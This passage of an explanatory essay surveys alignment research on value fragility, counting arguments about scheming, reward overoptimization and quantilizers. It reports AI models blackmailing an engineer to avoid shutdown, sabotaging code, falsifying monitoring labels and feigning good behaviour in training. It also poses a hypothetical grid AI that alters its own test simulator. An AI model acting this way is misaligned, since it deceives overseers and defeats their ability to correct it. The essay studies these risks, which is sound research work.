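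Suppose an aligned solution makes no errors and a simpler shortcut makes an average error of 0.001 per example, but the aligned solution's complexity penalty is larger by 100 times the natural logarithm of the number of examples. After a million examples, the shortcut's errors total 1,000, which is less than the aligned solution's extra penalty of about 1,380, so the learner selects the shortcut. After two million examples, the errors total 2,000 and the extra penalty is about 1,450, so the learner selects the aligned solution. More data solves the problem here only because the shortcut keeps making errors on the training examples. If the two solutions differ only in situations that never come up in training, the learner will select the shortcut however many examples it trains on.

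The reply to this is that training supplies much of the right information, and that small additions can make a large difference. In the coin experiment, the problem disappeared when Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just a couple of percent of the training games. An enormous number of strange rules would also have fitted those games, but the AI learned to collect the coin.

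Something similar may be true of human character. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model first learns to imitate many different characters from human text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the assistant. If this is right, training doesn't have to get the fifty features right one at a time. Human writing is full of people who are honest, kind and averse to cruelty all at once, so training can select these traits together by selecting a character. Picking one character from a million takes about 20 bits, however many traits the character has. The character is then the common cause from the earlier calculation, but this works only if human text includes a character that people would trust with far more power than any person has had.

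### The dispute over counting

Researchers argued about most of these points in 2024, after Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked a related argument about "scheming". A scheming AI behaves well in training because it wants to gain power later. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, had written a report on the possibility. One argument in it is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to do well in training, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would help it reach that goal. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so, other things equal, we should expect training to produce one.

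Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, replied with a parody. A neural network that generalizes has to give specific answers to questions it hasn't seen, whereas one that has only memorized its training data can answer them in any way. There are therefore "more" networks that memorize, so by the same reasoning we should expect training to produce one of those. But trained networks usually do generalize.

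They illustrated this with a network that learned four-digit addition from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. If every possible table of answers were equally likely, getting half the unseen sums right would mean hitting a target of about 614 million bits. The 992 correct answers contain only about 14,000 bits. Such networks still generalize, so nearly all the missing information must come from their inductive biases, which strongly favour rules like addition over random tables.

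This matters for the defence about information because it means training can hit a target far smaller than the examples alone would allow. But the same biases may not favour human values, since addition is a simple rule and human values, according to the complexity thesis, are not simple.

Belrose and Pope cited work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues showing that networks can fit their training data without generalizing. Goldstein's team deliberately trained networks that were almost perfect on their training data but no better than a coin flip on new data. An ordinarily trained network got 98.5% of the new cases right. The bad networks were often very similar internally to those that ordinary training finds. Bad solutions were therefore plentiful and close by, and ordinary training still didn't produce them.

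Belrose and Pope blamed the error on the principle of indifference, the rule that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. They also doubted that an AI contains a goal, separate from its habits, that we could imagine drawing from a list. They compared this idea to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument about a frog that snaps at both flies and small black dots. Fodor argued that natural selection could not have favoured aiming at flies over aiming at dots, since both aims catch the same flies. Belrose and Pope thought that only the frog's behaviour in the situations it is likely to meet matters. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

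Critics answered that Belrose and Pope should have counted the ways of building a network or writing a program, not the tables of answers. A program that needs only 100 of the 1,000 bits in a memory leaves 900 bits free, so 2⁹⁰⁰ settings of the memory contain it, while a program that needs all 1,000 bits appears in only one setting. Counted this way, simple rules greatly outnumber complicated ones, so the count predicts that networks will generalize.

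One critic argued that the same count gives reason to worry about an AI's goals. An instruction to pursue whatever goal happens to be written in a certain part of memory is shorter than an instruction to be helpful, and would give the AI an arbitrary goal. A sufficiently clever AI with an arbitrary goal would also do well in training, because it would see that good behaviour helps it survive. Researchers could easily correct the coin-collecting AI, but it was nowhere near clever enough to reason this way, so its case is little evidence about an AI that is. The critic granted that deception takes extra computation, which makes it less likely, and that counting arguments are negligible evidence if we can rule out scheming for other reasons.

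A reviewer of the essay then asked what the counting still shows once simplicity sets the weights. Suppose a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that its chance of heads is between about 0.57 and 0.63. The number of wrong guesses doesn't matter if nearly all of them are very improbable. A defender replied that under every reasonable weighting he could think of, most of the probability still goes to goals that people wouldn't want. The reviewer wondered why the same reasoning wouldn't rule out image recognition, or assistants that follow instructions in languages that hardly appear in their instruction training.

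The critics are right that the essay's count of answer tables is a poor model of how networks learn, but Belrose and Pope offered it as a parody of bad reasoning, and it still works as one. Once we weigh goals by how likely training is to produce them, the number of bad goals adds very little. But refuting one argument for scheming doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1%. AIs could learn to deceive people for other reasons, for instance because their training accidentally rewards it. An AI can also have bad goals without scheming, so the essay doesn't address most of the small-target claim.

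People have continued to argue both sides. Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, likens counting arguments to creationists' calculations about proteins. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, objects that they offer no testable theory to support their view that training produces alien preferences. *Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a milder position than Belrose and Pope. It accepts a counting argument as some evidence, but says the argument should count for less the further it departs from how developers really train AIs.

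### How far alignment training carries over

Experiments on current models can test whether good behaviour in one area leads to good behaviour in others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models, made by Anthropic, could pursue a goal by doing something unethical. In one dilemma, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

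The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations very similar to those in the tests. Misbehaviour fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on cases like the tests did not improve the model's behaviour in separate, broader audits. In terms of the fifty features, the training fixed a few and left the others unchanged.

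They then trained the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. In these examples the AI faced no temptation and took no action itself. This training worked as well on the tests as the largest set of direct examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model also did better in the broader audits. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As the last step in preparing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the researchers skipped that step, the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

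These results are evidence against independence. A model that learned to counsel other people also stopped blackmailing them, so the two kinds of behaviour must share some cause. But the features moved together only under some kinds of training, so how independent they are depends partly on what developers do.

Kutasov and colleagues also offer an explanation for the original failures. Claude's earlier safety training consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in an unfamiliar situation the model seems to have fallen back on what it had learned from general text, treating the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and behaving as an AI in such a story might. In one test, it misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Human text therefore supplies information about bad characters as well as good ones, and a good deal of science fiction is about machines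 that turn on people. When the researchers added documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, none of which were about the tests, the rate of blackmail in another experiment fell from 65% to 19%.

The fifty-feature calculation can be applied to an AI that faces 50 such dilemmas, has to behave well in all of them, and has the same independent chance of failing each one. With a 22% failure rate, it succeeds about once in 250,000 attempts, which makes an 18-bit target. At 3%, it succeeds about 22% of the time, and at 1%, about 61% of the time. Small improvements in reliability can therefore turn a tiny target into a fairly large one, but a 1% failure rate is still far too high for a system that will face thousands of dilemmas.

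In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models different documents about how they were meant to behave, then trained them on identical examples of good behaviour. The models could end up with different values because the examples alone were consistent with more than one set, as defenders of the small-target claim would expect. The documents supplied the information that decided between them.

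The record outside these experiments is mixed. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal document at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". It even says it would be hard to choose between what Claude 3 Opus would want on full reflection and what an average human would want. If that is right, training brought Claude 3 Opus close to a target that random goals would almost never hit. The document still treats the general problem as unsolved.

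In the summer of 2026, Anthropic published four case studies in which leading models from several companies sabotaged code, assisted fraud, falsified labels used to monitor AIs, and coached whistleblowers. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey leads research at Anthropic into what happens inside its models and helped propose the persona selection model, so he has no obvious reason to play down how well character training works. He added that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down. This makes it harder to tell whether a model behaves well because of its character or for some other reason.

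All these tests also stay fairly close to what the models learned in training. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares them to testing a fork-recognition program on a new fork of a familiar design. A harder test would be a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table. The post likens this harder test to training a chatbot and then relying on it to run the world. Kutasov and colleagues' advice experiment is the most encouraging result here, because the training differed so much from the tests. But the model still faced short fictional dilemmas, and it had no power to decide what the future would be like.

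## What happens when a proxy is selected hard

Much of the difficulty in measuring optimization comes from choosing a base distribution. A language model provides one, because it assigns a probability to every possible answer to a question before anyone selects among the answers. Researchers can therefore measure in bits how strongly they select and check how the selection affects the results. They usually have to select with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what they want. A common proxy is a reward model, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer.

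### Keeping the best of n

In best-of-n sampling, we draw n answers from a language model and keep the one the reward model scores highest. If n is 1,024, the winner typically ranks near the top 1/1,024 of everything the model might have written, which is about 10 bits by Yudkowsky's measure. In general, best-of-n applies roughly log₂ n bits of optimization to the proxy.

Researchers more often report the relative entropy between the winners and the model's ordinary answers. The usual formula is

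ln n − (n − 1)/n

in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). For n = 1,024 this comes to 5.9 nats, or 8.6 bits.

The two figures differ because best-of-n doesn't select exactly the top 1/1,024 of answers. A method that always picked at random from that region would make each answer in it 1,024 times as likely, and its relative entropy would be exactly 10 bits. Best-of-n makes the best answers about 1,024 times as likely but those at the edge of the region only 377 times, and it misses the region 37% of the time. Relative entropy averages the logarithms of these factors, which puts it (n − 1)/n nats below log n. That gap is always less than 1 nat, or about 1.44 bits.

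The formula also assumes that we never draw the same answer twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is only an upper bound on the relative entropy. In their example, a model has two equally likely answers, one better than the other. Once the better answer appears, further draws change nothing, so the relative entropy never exceeds 1 bit. The formula still gives 8.6 bits for n = 1,024 and keeps growing with n. It is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1, so with 1,024 draws, every answer should have a probability far below one in a million. Essays easily meet this condition, unlike answers to yes-or-no questions.

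### Where the true reward turns down

Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied how much selection it takes for this to happen. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model and trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then selected answers with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

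As they selected harder, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They tested both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model itself to earn higher scores. If d is the square root of the relative entropy in nats, the curves that fitted the gold score were

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on such things as the proxy's size and its training data. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the relative entropy. For example, if a proxy gave its best results at n = 1,024, the curve would put the whole gain at zero by about 24 nats, or an n of roughly 55 billion. Reinforcement learning loses its gain more gradually, at about 7.4 times the relative entropy of its peak.

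Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested its prediction up to n = 60,000, or about 16 bits. Larger proxies and more training data gave higher gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Replacing a language model of 1.2 billion parameters with one of 6 billion didn't help in the same way, and the gold score peaked at almost the same relative entropy.

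"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" warns against using relative entropy to compare different methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. A model can change in ways that raise relative entropy without affecting either reward model's score, just as a machine can move the switches of a combination lock without opening it.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. It uses GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score.

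Normally distributed noise in the proxy is not enough to explain the fall in true quality. Suppose a proxy's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of quality on average. The selected options are worse on average than their scores suggest, but selecting harder still improves average quality. Gao and colleagues concluded that either the noise follows a different distribution or something else goes wrong at high scores.

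### How much selection the data can support

The most recent measurements concern the amount of training data, for which the 2022 experiments found no clean rule. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers to each. For each proxy, they looked for the n that gave the highest average gold score.

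The gain at this peak grew roughly with √ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but √ln M by only 1.4. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √ln M explained 99.2% of the variation, one based on ln M explained 99.0%, and one based on √M explained 80.3%. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that returns to data diminish very quickly, which is true of both curves. The pattern persisted when the team added enough noise to change a third of the labels.

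Their theory also implies a limit on what selection could achieve with a perfect proxy. If the quality of answers follows a normal distribution, K nats of relative entropy can raise average quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations. For the best of 1,024 answers, the limit is 3.4 standard deviations, and a perfect proxy would achieve about 3.2. Limited data adds a second limit of the same form, with K replaced by roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Selection past that point can't be relied on to bring further benefit. By this rule, each doubling of the data justifies about one more bit of selection.

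The theory assumes that we can't learn anything about one answer from another. This is plainly untrue of the reward models in the experiment, since they worked on prompts they hadn't been trained on. The close fit is therefore better evidence for the curve than for the theory's explanation of it. Aouad and colleagues also haven't tested the rule with human preferences, or by training a language model instead of choosing among its answers.

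### Rare, enormous errors

The shape of a proxy's errors can matter more than their average size. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a limit on relative entropy may provide no protection if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Developers commonly penalize relative entropy in reinforcement learning to keep a model close to its original behaviour, where they trust the reward model most.

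For example, let the chance that a proxy overrates an answer by more than t points be 1/t². An error of more than a million points then occurs once in a trillion answers. A model that learned to produce such an answer once in 100,000 times would raise its average proxy score by at least 10 points. The relative entropy would be only about 0.00015 nats, because the model would answer as before the rest of the time. With a higher threshold, the same gain would require even less relative entropy. If the errors were instead normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point, producing million-point errors at the same rate of once in 100,000 would require about 5 million nats.

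The overrated answers may be no better than ordinary ones, and they are too rare to change the average true value much. The proxy score can therefore rise without limit while the true value stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". They found the same contrast when they modelled selection as keeping only answers above an ever higher proxy score. If the error is heavy-tailed, an extreme score is almost always due to the error, so the expected true value falls back to the average. If the error is light-tailed enough and independent of the true value, the expected true value keeps rising, as long as the true value has no upper limit.

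Falling back to the average means losing only the benefit of selection, which is milder than the word "catastrophic" suggests. Selection does actual harm only if the answers that the proxy overrates also tend to be worse than average.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores given by two openly available reward models. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and 16,000 answers written by a chatbot. One test gave ambiguous results, but overall the scores were consistent with light tails. They also searched for text that would fool the larger reward model. A chatbot that produced the best of this text 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward. That would take 13 nats of optimization, about as much as picking the best of 1.7 million answers.

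This is reassuring about those reward models, but the theorem that guarantees good results when errors have light tails also requires the errors to be independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues doubted that they are. They also noted that heavy tails are common in the real world, so future sources of reward may have them.

A different penalty can help. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces relative entropy with Rényi divergence, which increases much more when a very rare answer becomes much more common. In the example with errors of a million points, the Rényi divergence of order 2 is about 4.6 nats, compared with 0.00015 for relative entropy, and it doesn't shrink as we raise the threshold. The paper proves that a fixed limit on this divergence prevents unlimited inflation of the reward for a class of heavy tails that fall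 faster than 1/t².

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit selection directly. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of an AI told to make money on the stock market. An AI that simply maximizes its winnings ignores whether it crashes the market in the process. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, starts from a base distribution of actions, such as those a human trader might take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities, which limits selection to log₂(1/q) bits.

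A quantilizer that picks from the top fraction q of a base distribution makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in that distribution, so the expected amount of any harm is also at most 1/q times as large. If one in a million human trading plans crashes the market, a quantilizer that picks from the top thousandth will crash it at most once in a thousand attempts on average. A maximizer would crash it every time if the most profitable plan were one that causes a crash.

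The bound applies even if we don't know which actions are harmful, and it doubles with each bit of optimization. Best-of-n has the same guarantee, since it never makes an answer more than n times as likely. *When to use quantilization* explains another of Taylor's results, that if we cap how much more likely any action can become, quantilizing gets the highest expected proxy score the cap allows.

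The guarantee is useful only if harm is rare enough in the base distribution. If an ordinary trader would crash the market once in a hundred attempts, a limit of a thousand times that rate gives no protection. The guarantee also weakens over long plans if the AI quantilizes each action separately. An AI that applies 3 bits of optimization to each of ten successive actions can apply 30 bits in total, which raises the limit on harm from a factor of 8 to a factor of about a billion. To keep the original limit, it has to quantilize over whole plans.

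### Milder optimization and a larger target

*Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (2023), by the alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen, connects this limit to the small-target claim. Gillen proposed that an AI should track how reliable its model of human values is and use that to decide how hard to optimize.

The argument treats error in the proxy as the harm. If a proxy is wrong by 0.001 on average across ordinary plans, on a scale from 0 to 1, then its average error across the top tenth of those plans is at most 0.01. Across the top thousandth, the limit is 1, the largest error possible on this scale. To keep the average error after selection to at most 0.1, an AI that applies 10 bits of optimization needs a proxy that is accurate to about 0.0001 on ordinary plans. With 3 bits, an accuracy of 0.0125 is enough, and far more proxies meet that standard.

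The set of goals that people could safely give an AI grows here, but the share of possible futures that are good stays the same. This still matters for the argument about AI because how precise the goal must be depends partly on how hard the AI optimizes. Developers can estimate the proxy's error on ordinary plans by testing it on examples they didn't use in training. Gillen also hoped that a mild optimizer could do a single task, such as running an experiment, without a full account of human values, because it would avoid unusual plans whose value it couldn't judge.

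Gillen noted that the negative logarithm of q corresponds to Yudkowsky's measure, and to Kosoy's when both use the same distribution of policies. As a very rough intuition, he compared an AI that picks from the top thousandth of human policies to a one-in-a-thousand human. That may be enough to help with research, but superhuman results would require more bits of optimization or a better base distribution.

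A commenter worried that developers would always be tempted to allow a little more optimization, and would learn only afterwards that they had crossed a threshold. Gillen agreed that this was a weakness. He also acknowledged that a quantilizer might build a maximizing successor, since nothing in the basic design prevents it. Another commenter, however, said that some quantilizing agents can avoid building one.

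### When a goal leaves something out

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically the fragility thesis, the claim that losing a small part of human values could ruin the result. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell described the world by a list of features, such as happiness and beauty. In their model, more of each feature is better, but resources are limited and each feature has a lowest possible level. The proxy includes only some of the features that people care about.

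They proved that when such a proxy reaches its maximum, every feature it omits is at its lowest level. If an omitted feature were any higher, the optimizer could lower it, use the saved resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, and raise the score.

*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) illustrates this with happiness x and beauty y, where total value is x + y and resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. The best available world has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimizer that counts only happiness ends with 4.25 happiness and no beauty. Total value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each, even though the optimizer has destroyed all the beauty.

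Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had another theorem that seemed to guarantee eventual harm. It relies on a condition called compactness, which here means that if we keep moving in any direction, we eventually run out of resources or fall below whatever level of value we have chosen. Neth, a philosopher, objected that the theorem yields a loss only if the lowest level of some omitted feature is low enough. In his example, beauty can't fall below zero, which can keep the result better than the starting point. He also pointed out that compactness rules out any account of value that limits how bad things can get, even though proxies can clearly fail on such accounts too.

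Neth's replacement is a condition he calls Actual Balance. It holds if the world now has more than the minimum of some omitted feature, and every achievable world with the minimum of that feature would be worse than the present one. Maximizing the proxy must then make things worse. In the example, the condition holds if the world starts with 3 of each feature and fails if it starts with 2. I think this is clearer than compactness, but it assumes much of the fragility thesis. We can't settle mathematically whether the omitted features matter that much, because that depends on human values.

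We also can't tell from the model how soon the harm arrives. Neth suggested "chill optimization", which means stopping as soon as things get worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires us to notice the decline, which may be hard when the damage is delayed or affects something we can't measure.

### A railway junction

Leaving out a feature is only one way for a proxy to be wrong. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI whose values agree with human values almost everywhere. In the paper's example, the AI controls two switches at a junction where two trains are approaching. People want both trains to go straight. One unnecessary turn causes a delay, and two turns cause a crash.

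| What the trains do | Human value | AI's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI is right about three of the four outcomes, but it ranks the crash highest. If we picked outcomes at random, their average human value would be 0.5. An AI that maximizes its own values picks the crash, which has a human value of zero.

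Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if optimizing it without limit drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting probabilities and the method of optimization. They assume that training can guarantee only that the AI's values differ from human values in at most a fraction β of all states. They also assume that values run from 0 to 1 and that the number of states is finite.

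Theorem 4.1 covers the case where people consider some states better than others but none perfect, so no state has a human value of 1. In this case, a catastrophic proxy that meets the training condition exists if and only if β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which is 1/4 at the junction. We can construct such a proxy by copying human values exactly and then changing the worst state's value to 1. If β is below this threshold, the AI's values can't differ from human values at all.

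Theorem 4.2 covers the case where people consider some states perfect, and assumes that human values take at least three different levels. A catastrophic proxy then exists if and only if β is at least

(number of perfect states + 1) ÷ (number of states)

If people gave a value of 1 to both trains going straight, the threshold would be 2/4. The AI would have to underrate the perfect outcome as well as overrate the crash, because if it only overrated the crash, it might be indifferent between the two and choose the perfect outcome. The more outcomes people would be fully satisfied with, the more mistakes the AI's values can contain before a catastrophic proxy becomes possible.

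The thresholds become very strict as the number of states grows. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, so if none is perfect, wrongly scoring just one of them, an error rate of about one in a million, can be catastrophic. But an optimizer needs all 20 bits to single out that setting. If it picks at random from the top 1,024 settings instead, it uses 10 bits and chooses the disastrous one only once in 1,024 attempts on average. Cross and colleagues recommend research on quantilizers for this kind of reason.

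They also extended the argument to a world that varies continuously, where a catastrophic proxy exists no matter how small the permitted disagreement is. The proxy follows human values almost everywhere but has a very thin spike at the worst point. In a third model, the AI cares about everything people care about but weighs those things differently. A restaurant's AI might value both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, yet sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve as many meals as possible. This third model addresses Neth's complaint that earlier work had considered only proxies that left out something people care about.

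All these theorems are about whether a catastrophic proxy exists in the limit of unbounded optimization, not how likely training is to produce one. Suppose training at the junction got one of the four outcomes wrong at random and gave it a random value between 0 and 1. The proxy would be catastrophic only if that outcome was the crash and its value was above 0.9, which has a chance of 1/4 × 1/10, or 1 in 40. Real training doesn't make mistakes this way, so 1 in 40 isn't an estimate of the danger, but it shows that a catastrophic proxy can exist and still be unlikely to arise. Cross and colleagues accept that the spiked proxy is not very natural. They would like to calculate probabilities by assuming that training favours simple goals, but the answer would depend on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and nobody knows which language corresponds to a given method of training.

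### The price of a safe goal

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) goes beyond an existence result by averaging over possible human values and environments. It gives a lower limit on how many bits of information about human values a proxy must contain before a highly capable AI can safely maximize it. The limit is a relative entropy divided by the probability that a capable AI could bring about a given outcome.

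In their simplest model, each outcome is either safe or unsafe. If one outcome in a thousand is safe and we want the AI to reach a safe one half the time, the relative entropy is about 4 bits. But the designers don't know in advance which outcomes will be achievable, so the proxy has to cover many alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the requirement rises to about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. They expect the requirement to be impossibly large for realistic outcomes, such as everything that might happen to a large piece of software over its lifetime.

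This limit depends on the assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. But people who learn that one train crash is bad can infer that most others are too. Marklund and colleagues tried to allow for this by grouping similar outcomes, but they still treated the groups as independent. A few principles that apply across groups could greatly reduce the information needed, much as a common cause reduced the number of bits in the fifty-feature calculation.

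A more hopeful result, called "Goldilocks' Law", applies to limited optimization. If some of the default policies are sometimes better than others, then for any positive number of bits, there is a proxy containing at most that much information that improves on the default when an AI optimizes it gently enough. For example, an AI that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for preventing outages might improve its maintenance under mild optimization. Under stronger optimization, it might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, and then alter the simulator that tests its code. The theorem shows that a useful proxy and a safe level of optimization exist, but the designers still have to find them.
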